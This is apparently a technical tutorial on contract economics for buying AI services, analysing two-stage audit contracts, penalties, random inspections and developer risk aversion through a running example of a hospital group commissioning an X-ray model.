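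The cheapest contract pays a developer four times as much for being flagged and then passing the audit as for a clean delivery. A careful developer that could trigger a flag on purpose would do so, since it would then expect about 1,013 instead of 338. If the client accounts for that option, the cost of auditing flagged deliveries rises to 1,013 + 0.1d, and at a price of 1,000 the client does better to audit the clean ones. Dütting and colleagues mention that the cheapest ordinary contract also sometimes pays less for a better outcome.

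Saig and colleagues acknowledge that gaming an evaluation creates a new action, which their model leaves out unless someone lists it. The list can also be long because a developer may be only partly careful, for example by testing two types of scanner out of five. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the supplier of an AI service choose both a model and how much computation to use, which gives it a continuous range of options. A client has to use a finite list, and it should focus mostly on the shortcuts that are cheap for the developer and hard to see in the first-stage signal.

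### How hard the calculation becomes

Each signal value either leads to an audit or doesn't, so every additional value doubles the number of possible policies. Two values give 4 policies, and twenty give about a million. Saig and colleagues show that the client can often ignore most of these policies.

If the developer has n possible actions, there is a cheapest contract that audits at most n − 1 signal values. This is because a linear program with n actions needs at most n − 1 positive payments and, as just proved, an audit that never leads to a payment is pointless. A client that distinguishes only careful from careless work needs to audit at most one signal value. With twenty signal values, it has 21 policies to check, or 211 if there are three actions. For any fixed number of actions, the work grows at a manageable rate as signal values are added. A similar result holds when the number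 of possible evaluation results is fixed.

The problem also stays easy with many actions if the signal and the audit result are independent given the action, better results are consistently stronger evidence of costlier actions, and the client wants the costliest action. Then the client needs to pay for at most one unaudited signal and one audit result, and never has to audit more than one signal value. The contract in the tuning example has this form, with one payment for a clean delivery and one for a pass after a flag.

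Without such conditions the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Saig and colleagues prove this by building contracts in which each audit can expose only some of the possible shortcuts, and each shortcut shows up in just two of the audits. The client must find the cheapest set of audits that exposes every shortcut. This is equivalent to the well-known hard problem of finding the smallest set of junctions that touches every road in a network. Even guaranteeing the client a fixed fraction of the best achievable benefit is NP-hard. A second theorem shows that finding the best contract is still hard when the signal and audit are independent, if better results do not consistently point to costlier work.

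Both conditions can fail in safety work. A careful developer may miss a fault that makes both a flag and a failed audit more likely, so the two results are linked even when the developer's care is known. Saig and colleagues leave open whether large problems with such a shared hidden cause are easy to solve. The ordering can also fail. If the signal is the number of faults the developer reports, a careful developer may look worse because it tests more and so reports more faults.

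With two or three signal values, the client can solve all four or eight linear programs, using a different audit probability after each signal if the results are linked. The hardness theorems matter more for an automated marketplace that prices thousands of contracts with many signals and many possible shortcuts.

Errors in the estimates are a bigger worry. Dütting and colleagues warn that cheapest contracts are sensitive to small errors in the probabilities, as the running example shows. A payment of 250 for a clean delivery makes the developer exactly indifferent between care and carelessness. If careful deliveries were really clean 88% of the time instead of 90%, care would raise the developer's average income by only 95, less than its cost of 100, so the developer would skip it. Raising the payment to 275 costs the client another 22.5 on average, but the developer would then still take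 care if it raised the chance of a clean delivery by 37 points instead of 40. A client that is unsure of its estimates should pay for some margin like this.

### When an inspection reveals the action itself

An audit in the running example gives imperfect evidence about the developer's work. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies a client that can instead pay to see the agent's action directly. The client promises a payment for success and may withhold it only if an inspection shows that the agent did not take the agreed action.

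In one of the paper's examples, good work costs the agent 0.35 and always succeeds, producing a value of 1. Middling work costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, and doing nothing succeeds one time in ten. Without inspection, the client must pay 0.5 for success to make good work the agent's best choice, which leaves the client 0.5. If the client spends 0.1 to check that the agent did good work, it can cut the payment to 0.35, because the agent would receive nothing for any other choice. The client then keeps 0.55, and it would keep slightly more by inspecting at random instead of every time.

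Finding the best fixed inspection plan is easy in this model, even with many actions, because there are few enough candidates to check them all. For each action the client might want, it can inspect that action and pay just enough to cover the agent's cost of taking it. Or it can leave that action uninspected, set the payment so that the agent is indifferent between it and some alternative, and inspect every action the agent would otherwise prefer.

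A client may withhold payment only from an agent it has caught, and this rule affects when auditing on suspicion is worthwhile. Suppose the audit in the running example never erred, and the client paid a single fee unless the developer failed the audit. Auditing every delivery would cost 100 + d. Auditing only flagged deliveries would cost 200 + 0.1d, because a careless developer would escape the audit half the time and the fee would have to be twice as high. Auditing only flagged deliveries would therefore be cheaper than auditing everything if d is above 111, and cheaper than the contract without audits if d is below 250.

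With the running example's actual audit, the same kind of contract costs 252 + 0.1d and is never worthwhile. Most of the difference in cost arises because this audit passes one careless developer in five. The cost of a plain fee with audits on suspicion thus depends heavily on how reliably the audit catches skipped work.

In Fallah and Jordan's model, an inspection shows without error whether the supplier took the safety step, but it shows nothing about the rest of the supplier's effort. This model suits a requirement with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether the developer ran a named test. An AAL-2 audit will sometimes be wrong, so the model of Saig and colleagues fits it better.

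### More than two stages

A client may want a third stage, such as a few interviews before a full audit. Saig and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work, but the tree method still applies to short ones. With three stages and two possible results at each, the client has 25 policies to compare.

At the other extreme, the client can buy evidence in tiny amounts at a constant price and stop whenever it likes. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, work out the best stopping rule for this case. The client keeps a running score equal to the evidence so far minus what it would expect by then from a developer making the agreed effort. The score wanders around zero if the developer makes this effort and tends to fall if it makes less. The client sets an upper and a lower threshold and buys evidence until the score reaches one of them. The developer receives a basic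 payment at the lower threshold, and the same payment plus a fixed bonus at the upper one.

Suppose the thresholds are 2 and −2. A developer making the agreed effort earns the bonus half the time, and one whose effort falls half a unit short earns it about 12% of the time. The client buys 4 units of evidence on average, the product of the thresholds' distances from zero. Moving the thresholds to 3 and −3 would cut the underperforming developer's chance to about 5% but raise the average to 9 units. The client therefore has to balance the cost of evidence against the size of the bonus it needs to offer.

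Georgiadis and Szentes prove that this rule is best when the developer dislikes risk strongly enough. If the developer dislikes risk only mildly, there is no best contract, because the client can always reduce its costs further by offering a larger bonus with a smaller chance of winning it.

Their analysis also covers a client that starts with a free signal. Under similar conditions, the client should buy more evidence only if the signal's score falls in a middle range. A very good or very bad score determines the payment by itself. If the hospital group counted errors on its 300 old X-rays, it might pay the bonus for fewer than 5 errors, pay only the basic amount for more than 30, and investigate anything in between. A signal that can only be flagged or clean has no middle range, so a client needs a finer first-stage signal to use this rule.

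Beginning an audit requires a large initial outlay on access and confidentiality, so the assumption of a constant price does not fit the decision to begin one. The assumption fits better once the auditors are on the developer's premises and reading test records one at a time. A client could use the tree method to decide which signals should trigger an audit, and a two-threshold rule to decide how many records the auditors read before reporting a pass or a fail.

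## Choosing which first-stage results to audit

In the running example, the cheapest contract audits the clean deliveries or none at all, whereas the hospital group's draft clause calls for an audit when the cheap test goes badly, as most people would expect. Economists call a policy lower-tailed if it audits bad first-stage results and upper-tailed if it audits good ones. They have disagreed about which to use since Baiman and Demski described situations that favour each.

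### The case for auditing bad results

Dye studied a client that sees an agent's output and can then pay to learn more about what the agent did. The client may audit at random, but Dye found that in a variety of settings it should instead set a critical level of output and investigate only when output falls below it. For the hospital group, this would mean auditing whenever the system makes more than a fixed number of errors on the 300 old images.

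*Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* (Kim and Suh, 1992) lets the client decide how much to spend on each investigation. It finds that when extra spending brings diminishing returns, the client should in many settings spend less the better the outcome was. The hospital group might pay for a full audit after 40 errors, a few days of interviews after 15, and nothing after 3.

*Moral Hazard and Endogenous Monitoring* (Setty, 2015) explains this result by saying that the client monitors more closely after poor outcomes because the agent is then more likely to have made little effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because a contract that works makes all developers careful, including the ones who get flagged. The client needs to know which results to audit to get the most incentive per dollar, and sometimes those are the good results.

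Dye's finding also depends on the assumptions that the agent is strictly averse to risk and that the quality of the work has a particular relation to the cost of inspecting it. Saig and colleagues think neither assumption fits the purchase of AI services well.

### Where risk is cheapest to place

Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné give a more general answer. In their model, the client cares only about averages, while the developer dislikes risk, so it would rather have 100 for certain than an even chance of 60 or 140. The signal and the audit result are independent given the developer's effort, and better results are always stronger evidence of effort.

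"Two-Stage Audit Contracts for AI" begins by comparing two policies that audit equally often, such as auditing the best tenth of results and auditing the worst tenth. Both policies cost the same in audits and, by the usual statistical measure, give the same amount of information about effort. They differ only in where they add risk to the developer's pay.

An audit gives the developer an incentive only if its result changes the payment, so it must make the payment riskier. A developer that dislikes risk wants higher average pay in return. The size of the increase depends on what the developer would have earned without the audit, which is more after a good first-stage result than after a bad one.

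Suppose the developer earns 100 for a bad first-stage result and 200 for a good one, and the client wants to audit one of them. The audit result will raise or lower the developer's utility, meaning its satisfaction from the money, by a fixed amount, equivalent to gaining or losing roughly 40 when pay is 100. The table shows the extra average pay the developer would need. Relative risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their income, and it is zero for someone who cares only about average income.

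| Relative risk aversion | Extra pay if the audit follows the bad result | Extra pay if it follows the good result | Cheaper to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Good results |
| 1/2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Either |
| 1 | 8.1 | 16.2 | Bad results |

Losing 40 matters less to a better-paid developer, so after good results the client can pay it less for bearing the same risk. But the prospect of that loss also motivates the developer less, so the client must vary the developer's pay by more to give the same incentive. The second effect is larger when risk aversion is strong.

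The general rule depends on two properties of the developer's utility function u: risk aversion, R = −u″/u′, and prudence, P = −u‴/u″. The further P exceeds R, the faster a rise in pay reduces the developer's dislike of a given gamble. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné prove that the client should audit good results if P is greater than 3R and bad results if P is less than 3R. If P equals 3R, only the number of audits matters.

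The factor of three comes from the two effects just described. The extra pay needed for a small swing in utility is proportional to R/(u′)². As pay rises, this quantity changes in proportion to R(R − P) + 2R², which equals R(3R − P), so it rises when P is below 3R and falls when P is above 3R. With constant relative risk aversion ρ and pay w, R is ρ/w and P is (1 + ρ)/w, so P exceeds 3R only when ρ is below 1/2, the boundary in the table.

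Most of the utility functions that economists commonly use lead to auditing bad results. Setty lists constant relative risk aversion of at least 1/2 and constant absolute risk aversion, in which a person dislikes a given gamble equally at any level of wealth. Setty's summary of Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's published result reverses the two directions. Their published paper, *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems* (2007), describes the choice as a balance between incentives and downside risk.

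An audit acts as a punishment when the client audits bad results and as a reward when it audits good ones. In the first case, the audit leaves the developer worse off on average than the same result without one. For example, when ρ = 1, the best contract gives the developer the same average pay after a given result whether or not an audit follows, but the audited pay is more variable, so a developer that dislikes risk would rather not be audited. This helps a client that worries about manipulation, because the developer has no reason to try to get flagged.

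Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné recommend deciding how often to audit before deciding which results to audit. The best frequency falls as the price of an audit rises, and it reaches 100% when audits are free. They give a formula for the best frequency at the boundary of 1/2. Let I be the information in the first-stage signal, J the information in the audit, and K the audit's price in the units of their model. The client audits every delivery if K is at most J/(I + J)² and none if K is at least J/I². In between, it audits a share (√(J/K) − I)/J of deliveries. If I is 1 and J is 4, the client audits every delivery at prices up to 0.16, a quarter of them at a price of 1, and none at prices of 4 or more.

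To use the rule, a client has to judge the developer's attitude to risk from its size and finances. A small X-ray company that could go under if it lost one fee is probably cautious, which favours auditing bad results. A large company with hundreds of contracts would barely notice losing one fee, so it may be nearly indifferent to risk.

*Disappointment Aversion, Corporate Standards, and Variance Analysis* suggests another reason why firms so often investigate poor results. In its model, the agent is disappointed when its performance falls short of a corporate standard, and the best policy is to investigate when performance is well out of range. This explanation seems more relevant to employees than to a company selling software.

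### Auditing both ends, mismatches and high performers

Some clients should audit very good and very bad results but not those in between. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné mention two cases where this is so. *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (Young, 1986) covers agents whose prudence is more than three times their risk aversion at some levels of pay and less than three times at others. *Variance Investigation in Agency Settings* (Lambert, 1985) covers first-stage signals that are correlated with the audit result even when the agent's effort is known.

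The correlation that Lambert studied is likely in safety work. For example, an odd batch of old images could spoil both the hospital group's short test and the auditor's own tests. There is also a practical reason to audit the best results, since a system that makes only one error in 300 may have been tuned to those images. A client that records only "flagged" or "clean" can't follow such a policy, so it should keep the actual error count. It would also need the count to follow Georgiadis and Szentes's two-threshold rule, under which the client investigates only results between the two thresholds.

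Sometimes the best trigger for an audit is a conflict between two pieces of evidence. In *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad*, Menichini and Simmons (2008) again consider the lender that cannot see a borrower's earnings, but give it an outside signal such as a credit rating. A borrower that reports low earnings repays less. When the lender buys the signal after signing the contract, it should audit a low report if the signal was good and accept the report if the signal was bad. After a bad signal, low earnings are common and a low report is usually true, so auditing would be expensive and deter few lies. Similarly, tax authorities in France, Israel and Italy estimate income from visible spending and audit returns that do not match the estimate.

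For the hospital group, this suggests comparing the cheap signal with the developer's own claims. Twenty errors on images from an old scanner are less suspicious if the developer warned that the system struggles with that scanner than if the developer reported a successful test. Menichini and Simmons study hidden earnings and audits that never err, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to hidden safety work. Still, a contract could reasonably set a lower threshold for an audit when the cheap test contradicts a specific claim by the developer.

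The case for auditing good results is strongest when the first-stage signal measures something other than safety. Suppose a developer divides its staff between visible features and safety testing. If the client audits safety only when the product performs poorly, the developer can put everyone on features, perform well and avoid the audit. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) proposes auditing the hard-to-measure tasks after high performance on the visible ones, so that effort on each kind of task makes effort on the other more worthwhile.

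Suppose good work on features raises the chance of hitting a speed target from 30% to 80%, and the client audits safety only when the developer hits the target. Passing the audit earns a bonus of 100, and safety work raises the chance of passing from 20% to 95%. Safety work then adds 60 to the expected bonus of a developer that works hard on features, but only 22.5 for one that doesn't. Sinclair-Desgagné shows that such a scheme is optimal under certain conditions, including, again, that prudence exceeds three times risk aversion. A client buying from a cautious small firm therefore can't take the theorem as a guarantee. Still, auditing safety only after bad scores on speed or everyday accuracy is a poor choice.

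### When the client can only reward

In the running example, auditing clean deliveries is better for a different reason. The developer cares only about its average payoff, and a flagged developer has already lost its whole fee, so under limited liability it can't lose more by failing an audit. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb make the same point more generally in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*: evidence about effort can be worthless to the client if it arrives when the payment is already zero.

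The client also cannot usefully reward a developer for passing an audit after a flag, because this happens 9.5% of the time with a careful developer and 10% of the time with a careless one. Auditing clean deliveries instead of flagged ones cuts the average payment from 225 to 113, but the audits cost 0.9d.

A much more accurate audit changes the answer. If the audit passed only 1% of careless deliveries, a careless developer would be flagged and then pass 0.5% of the time. Being flagged and then passing would be 19 times more likely for a careful developer than for a careless one, whereas a clean signal alone is only 1.8 times more likely. The costs would then be as follows.

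| Policy | Payment | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never audit | 250 if clean | 225 |
| Audit flagged deliveries | 1,111 if flagged and then passes | 106 + 0.1d |
| Audit clean deliveries | 118 if clean and then passes | 101 + 0.9d |

The client should audit clean deliveries when d is below about 6, flagged deliveries when d is between about 6 and about 1,194, and none when d is higher. Clean deliveries are nine times as common as flagged ones, so auditing them becomes too expensive at a much lower d. Saig and colleagues found the same sequence in data on AI coding tests.

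But no sensible client would sign the middle contract. It pays nothing for a clean delivery, so a careful developer goes unpaid nine times in ten. As in the tuning example, the developer would want to be flagged, since it would then expect 1,056 instead of 106.

The obvious remedy is to require that a flagged delivery never earn more than a clean one. Under this rule, the cheapest way to audit only flagged deliveries is to pay 204 for a clean delivery or a flagged one that passes, which costs 203 + 0.1d on average. Auditing clean deliveries is now cheapest up to an audit price of about 128, and auditing flagged ones is cheapest between 128 and 219. Above 219, the client should not audit. At 1,000, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit, the client would give up auditing.

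Saig and colleagues study a looser restriction, in which an audit may never raise the payment above what the developer would have received after the same signal without an audit. That would not prevent the 1,111 contract, because a client that audits every flagged delivery can promise any sum for an unaudited one and never have to pay it.

How accurate must the audit be before flagged deliveries are worth auditing? The table below repeats the calculation for three error rates.

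| Careless deliveries that pass the audit | Prices at which auditing flagged deliveries is cheapest | The same, if a flagged delivery may not earn more than a clean one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None |
| 5% | 41 to 893 | None |
| 1% | 6 to 1,194 | 128 to 219 |

The restriction raises the share of careless developers that the audit has to catch from about 90% to slightly more than 95%. That rate is hard to reach with an AAL-2 audit, which can miss forged records. A client that can only offer rewards, and whose developer is indifferent to risk, therefore has little reason to audit on suspicion.

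### What favours auditing suspicious deliveries

Most real contracts differ from this model in ways that favor the intuitive policy. One difference is the developer's attitude to risk. Suppose the developer has a relative risk aversion of 1, could earn 200 on other work, and finds careful work as unwelcome as losing a third of its pay. It would then accept a guaranteed 300 to work carefully. With the original audit, which passes 20% of careless deliveries, the cheapest contracts are now as follows:

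| Policy | Payments | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never audit | 332 if clean; 120 if flagged | 311 |
| Audit flagged deliveries | 302 if clean; 300 if flagged and then passes; 108 if flagged and then fails | 301 + 0.1d |
| Audit clean deliveries | 321 if clean and then passes; 152 if clean and then fails; 227 if flagged | 304 + 0.9d |

Auditing flagged deliveries is better than auditing clean ones at any audit price, and better than not auditing as long as d is below about 103. The contract also looks like one a lawyer might draft. The developer gets a fee of about 300, but loses nearly two-thirds of it if a delivery is flagged and then fails the audit. This happens to a careful developer once in 200 deliveries and to a careless one twice in five, so the threat is strong and a careful developer bears very little risk.

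Audits are worth paying for here only because the developer is risk-averse. A developer with the same alternatives that cared only about its average pay would accept 333 for a clean delivery and nothing for a flagged one, and the client would get careful work for an average of 300 without any audits. The case for auditing flagged deliveries is also stronger in this example than Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's rule would suggest. At a relative risk aversion of 1/2, where their rule is neutral, auditing flagged deliveries is still the cheapest policy up to an audit price of about 54. This is because the developer in their model can adjust its effort by small amounts, and the evidence from the two stages is added together. In the running example the developer either does the work or skips it, so the likelihood ratios multiply, and a failed audit after a flag is 80 times more likely from a careless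 developer than from a careful one.

However, audits can save this client at most about 10 per delivery, which is all it pays the developer for bearing risk when it doesn't audit. If audits cost 1,000, risk aversion alone would not justify them.

Penalties beyond the fee would help further, because the client could impose them when a system is flagged and then fails the audit, which seldom happens to a careful developer. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* finds a similar link in a broader model, where the best scheme relies less on rewards and more on punishments as monitoring shifts from detecting good news to detecting bad news.

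The most practical reason to audit on suspicion is probably the need to prove a breach. Few developers would agree to lose a whole fee because of a short test on 300 images. In *The Impact of Verifiability on Contracts*, Gode and Singh (2000) observe that an agent may dispute a signal that contradicts it and demand verification. They study what an agent knows about its own productivity rather than how hard it works, but a developer accused of carelessness would have the same objection.

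If the contract allows the client to withhold payment only after a failed audit, the client can no longer use the scheme that costs 225 and never audits. For the developer that cares only about averages, and with the original audit, paying the single fee of 253 and auditing only flagged deliveries costs 252 + 0.1d on average. Auditing every delivery costs 127 + d, with a fee of only 133 because a careless developer is much more likely to be caught. Auditing only clean deliveries costs 269 + 0.9d and is never the best choice.

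Auditing on suspicion is therefore the cheapest policy whenever the audit price d is above about 139. At a price of 1,000, this policy costs 352, compared with 1,127 for auditing everything. The result requires only a rule that the client must prove carelessness before cutting the developer's pay. It doesn't require a near-perfect audit or a cautious developer. The client must still decide whether the developer's care is worth 352.

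These figures exclude the harm an audit may prevent by finding a fault before it reaches patients. If auditing a flagged delivery prevented harm worth 400 on average, and auditing a clean one prevented harm worth 50, the net cost to the hospital group of an audit priced at 1,000 would be 600 after a flag and 950 after a clean signal.

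## Setting penalties and random checks

Many real contracts go beyond limited liability and make a supplier that breaks its promises repay fees, forfeit a deposit or pay agreed damages. With such penalties, the client no longer has to deter carelessness by offering a fee so large that the supplier would not want to risk losing it. The client can also spend less on audits by raising the penalty and auditing less often, but only up to a point.

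### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the client pays a fixed fee and may reduce it only after a failed audit. Let F be the penalty, meaning everything the developer loses by failing, whether that comes out of the fee or its own funds. The penalty deters carelessness if it costs a careless developer more than a careful one, on average, by at least the cost of care:

F × (chance of a flag and a failed audit if careless − the same chance if careful) ≥ cost of care.

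In the running example, the two chances are 40% and 0.5%, a difference of 39.5 percentage points, so F must be at least 100 ÷ 0.395, or about 253. If the developer is careful, the client audits only 10% of deliveries.

If the client ignored the signal and audited deliveries at random, it would have to audit 53% of them under the same penalty. At 1,000 per audit, it would spend an average of 527 per delivery on audits instead of 100.

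The fee must also be 253 if the developer has nothing else to lose. If the developer puts down a deposit of 100, it can lose that too, so the fee can fall to 153. With a deposit of 152, the fee can fall to 101, the least a careful developer would accept, since the fee has to cover the work and an average of about 1 in undeserved penalties. The client's average total cost is then 100 + 0.1d instead of 252 + 0.1d.

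A client could avoid audits by charging 250 for every flag, but a careful developer would then pay the penalty once in ten deliveries instead of once in 200.

A developer may also skip only part of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency, which rises to 69% over three yearly audits. The lesson from the example is that better detection and targeting help more than adding auditors.

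Suppose the hospital group's developer must run 20 tests that cost 5 each, and skipping one raises its chance of a flag only from 10% to 12%. With the same kind of auditor, the developer's chance of being caught is 0.12 × 0.32, or about 4%, so the penalty for skipping one test must be at least 130. A flat penalty of 253 for any missing test is therefore large enough, but a twentieth of that for each missing test, or about 13, is too small. Charging in proportion to the missing work encourages small shortcuts, even though it looks fair.

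### Why the stakes keep rising

Deterrence depends on the product of a penalty and a probability, so the client can double the penalty, audit half as many flagged deliveries and deter carelessness just as well. The developer's average pay stays the same, and the client spends half as much on audits.

Saig and colleagues prove that the same problem arises when the client can only offer rewards. The client commits to auditing a random share of deliveries, such as 10% of the software modules that pass a first evaluation. It can change any such contract by reducing the chance of an audit after some signal from p to a smaller p′. It then multiplies each payment that follows an audit by p/p′, and the payment without an audit by (1 − p)/(1 − p′). The developer's average income from every action is unchanged, so the developer makes the same choice and the client spends less on audits.

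The table applies this to two contracts from the running example, where each audit costs 1,000. One penalizes a failed audit after a flag, and the other pays only for a clean delivery that passes an audit.

| Share of the relevant deliveries audited | Penalty for failing after a flag | Average total cost | Reward for passing after a clean signal | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 253 | 200 | 132 | 1,013 |
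| 10% | 2,532 | 110 | 1,325 | 203 |
| 1% | 25,316 | 101 | 13,245 | 122 |

The costs approach 100 and 113, the amounts the client would pay if audits were free, but never reach them. No contract is the best, because another with higher stakes and rarer audits is always slightly cheaper. The exception is when the client could do just as well without any costly audits.

Economists have long known about this problem. Saig and colleagues credit James Mirrlees with a similar result for contracts without audits, and note that Dye avoided it by assuming a risk-averse agent and a limit on payments. Ezra and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the client inspects with a tiny probability and pays the agent a huge sum only if an inspection finds good work. They consider this useless in practice, and they are surely right, since with the reward of 13,245, a careful developer would get paid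 about once in 117 deliveries.

### What limits a penalty

The most important limit is the developer's wealth. If the developer has only 500 to lose, a penalty of 25,316 deters it no more than a penalty of 500. If the client then audits 1% of flagged deliveries, carelessness adds only about 2 to the developer's expected penalties and saves it 100, so the contract deters almost nothing despite its large stated penalty.

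Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's total liability, often at about a year's fees. English and American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the client's loss or its legitimate interest in the work. A client should therefore calculate its audit rate from the amount it could collect, which may be much less than the amount in the contract.

Risk aversion is a stronger argument against huge rewards than against huge penalties. If a developer has no other income and a relative risk aversion of 1/2, a client that halves the audit rate has to quadruple the reward to keep the same incentive, so the average payment doubles. Risk aversion also makes a large penalty worse for any developer who incurs it, but a careless developer is 80 times as likely to incur it as a careful one. If the estimated error rates are right, a careful developer needs only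 modest compensation for the risk.

However, the error rates may be wrong, and even a good auditor fails some careful developers. In the running example, undeserved penalties cost a careful developer about 1.3 per delivery on average, whether the client chooses frequent audits with small penalties or rare audits with large ones. Paying 253 once in 200 deliveries is an ordinary business expense, but if the penalty is 25,316, a single mistake by an auditor could bankrupt the developer, even though it happens only once in 20,000 deliveries. The larger penalty also gives the developer more reason to fight the finding in court or forge its records.

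Like a reward, the penalty needs a margin for error. If the cheap test flagged only 40% of careless deliveries instead of 50%, the penalty would have to be 317. A hospital group unsure of its test might therefore set the penalty at 320 or more, provided the developer could pay it.

### Two rules that restore a best contract

Saig and colleagues propose two restrictions, and show that either is enough to guarantee that a best contract exists.

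Under a no-commitment rule, the contract fixes the payments but not the audit rates. This is realistic because, as *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) points out, it is extremely difficult to monitor whether a client is keeping to a random audit policy. A developer that goes a year without an audit can't tell whether it was lucky or the client stopped auditing. The developer will believe in random audits only if the client has nothing to gain by always auditing or by never auditing. The payment without an audit must therefore equal the price of the audit plus the average payment after one. As a result, the client can't promise an enormous reward after a rare audit, because it would then prefer to skip the audit.

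Under the other restriction, the reduction-only rule, an audit may lower the payment for a given signal but never raise it. The client therefore can't increase the reward for passing an audit without offering at least as much to developers it does not audit, which soon becomes expensive.

Saig and colleagues compare the rules in a small example where the developer has two free shortcuts. One makes a good first-stage signal less likely, and the other makes a good audit result less likely.

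| Developer's choice | Cost | Chance of a good signal | Chance of a good audit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the work | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Skip work that affects the signal | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| Skip work that affects the audit | 0 | 60% | 40% |

An audit costs 1. If the client has to audit either always or never after a given signal, its cheapest contract audits every good signal and pays 16.67 if the audit result is also good. A developer that does all the work earns this payment 36% of the time, for an average of 6. Taking the shortcut that affects the signal earns 5 on average and saves 1, so the developer is indifferent between the two. Taking the shortcut that affects the audit earns only 4. The audits therefore deter this second shortcut more than necessary, so the client can audit less often.

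| Rule | Good signals audited | Payment without an audit | Payment after a good audit result | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audits | 100% | – | 16.67 | 6.6 |
| Reduction only | 62.5% | 13.33 | 13.33 | 6.375 |
| No commitment | 52.5% | 10.53 | 15.88 | 6.315 |

All three contracts pay the developer 6 on average and nothing after a bad signal or a bad audit result. They differ only in the audit bill, which is 0.6 times the audit rate because 60% of signals are good. With random audits, both shortcuts earn the developer exactly 5, so neither is deterred more than necessary. The audit bill falls by 38% under the reduction-only rule and by 48% under the no-commitment rule, but the total cost falls by only 3% to 4%.

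Random audits can't make the developer do anything that non-random audits couldn't. Under either rule, the best contract with random audits costs no more than the best one with non-random audits, and it saves at most the average price of auditing every delivery. Saig and colleagues leave open how large the saving can get within that limit.

The saving can be larger in the running example. With rewards only and audits priced at 124, the client pays about 225 whether it audits all clean deliveries or none. Under the reduction-only rule, it can audit a random 42% of clean deliveries and pay 182 for each clean delivery unless it fails an audit, for a total cost of about 207. Random audits of clean deliveries are the cheapest choice under this rule at any audit price between about 66 and 234. At an audit price of 1,000, the client would still do best not to audit.

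Random inspection also helps in Ezra and colleagues' example, where always inspecting leaves the client with 0.55. They report that the client could keep about 0.61 by inspecting three times in seven and paying 0.35 for success, which equals the agent's cost of good work. But the agent would then do nothing, because that would earn it 0.02 on average, while good work would earn it nothing. Paying 0.375 and inspecting one time in three solves this problem and leaves the client with about 0.59, still more than 0.55.

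Both of Saig and colleagues' restrictions rely on limited liability. The reduction-only rule allows a penalty of 25,316, so a contract that permits penalties larger than the fee must also cap them.

Higher penalties may also achieve less than expected if the client cannot commit to an audit rate. In the inspection game in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often, and the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. Laboratory experiments that the paper cites also find that inspection falls when punishment rises, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

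### Random inspections for safety

Fallah and Jordan model random inspections specifically for safety, without a first-stage signal. Again, let k be the cost of the safety step and α the chance that skipping it leads to harm, and let β be the chance of an inspection. The supplier loses its pay if either the harm or the inspection exposes it, so it takes the safety step if its average pay T satisfies

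T × [1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)] ≥ k.

Without inspections, β is zero and the condition becomes αT ≥ k, which no share of the client's revenue can satisfy if harm is too rare. Random inspections solve this problem. The client can then deter carelessness by inspecting more or by paying more, since higher pay gives the developer more to lose. The table gives the cheapest combination at three inspection prices, assuming that the safety step is the developer's only choice.

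| Price of an inspection | Average pay | Deliveries inspected | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 159 | 63% | 315 |
| 1,000 | 318 | 31% | 626 |
| 4,000 | 636 | 15% | 1,231 |

Each time the price of an inspection quadruples, the client pays the developer twice as much and inspects about half as often. Fallah and Jordan prove more generally that, when payments are proportional to value, the client never responds to more expensive inspections by inspecting more often or paying the developer a smaller share of the value.

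In the running example, if an audit costs 1,000 and never errs, auditing only the deliveries that the cheap signal flags would cost the client 300 on average, less than half the 626 it pays when it inspects without using the signal.

When safety itself becomes more expensive, the client again has to pay the supplier more, but it doesn't always have to inspect more. In Fallah and Jordan's model, the supplier also chooses how hard to work on the rest of the product. In an example with six levels of effort, the best inspection rate sometimes falls as the safety step gets more expensive. If pay stayed fixed, the client would need more inspections. But the client also raises the supplier's pay, which can deter carelessness enough to make some inspections unnecessary. A regulator that responds to expensive safety requirements only by adding inspectors may therefore be choosing the wrong remedy.

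Fallah and Jordan also consider a client with many suppliers and a fixed number of inspectors. Even when two suppliers are identical, the client may do better to concentrate extra inspections on one than to divide them between both. In one of their examples, the client nets more than twice as much from a supplier when it raises that supplier's inspection rate ten points above the minimum as when it raises the rate five points.

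A more worrying result concerns suppliers that differ only in how much they cost to inspect. If half are expensive to inspect, and the client could pay each supplier enough to ensure safety without inspections, then once there are enough suppliers, the client never inspects the expensive half and pays them more instead. A developer can therefore gain by making itself hard to inspect, for example by keeping its test records in an awkward format. The hospital group can guard against this by specifying the format in the contract and charging the developer for any extra audit time it causes.

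### Combining certain and random audits

A client that expects to collect the whole penalty should audit flagged deliveries first. In the running example, an audit after a flag deters plain carelessness ten times as effectively as an audit after a clean signal. Auditing all flagged deliveries means auditing 10% of careful deliveries and produces a 39.5-point difference in failure rates, while auditing all clean ones means auditing 90% of careful deliveries and produces a 35.5-point difference.

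If the penalty F is large enough, the client can audit a random sample of flagged deliveries instead of all of them. If F is too small, the client should audit every flagged delivery and enough randomly chosen clean ones to bring F × (0.395 + 0.355m) up to 100, where m is the share of clean deliveries audited.

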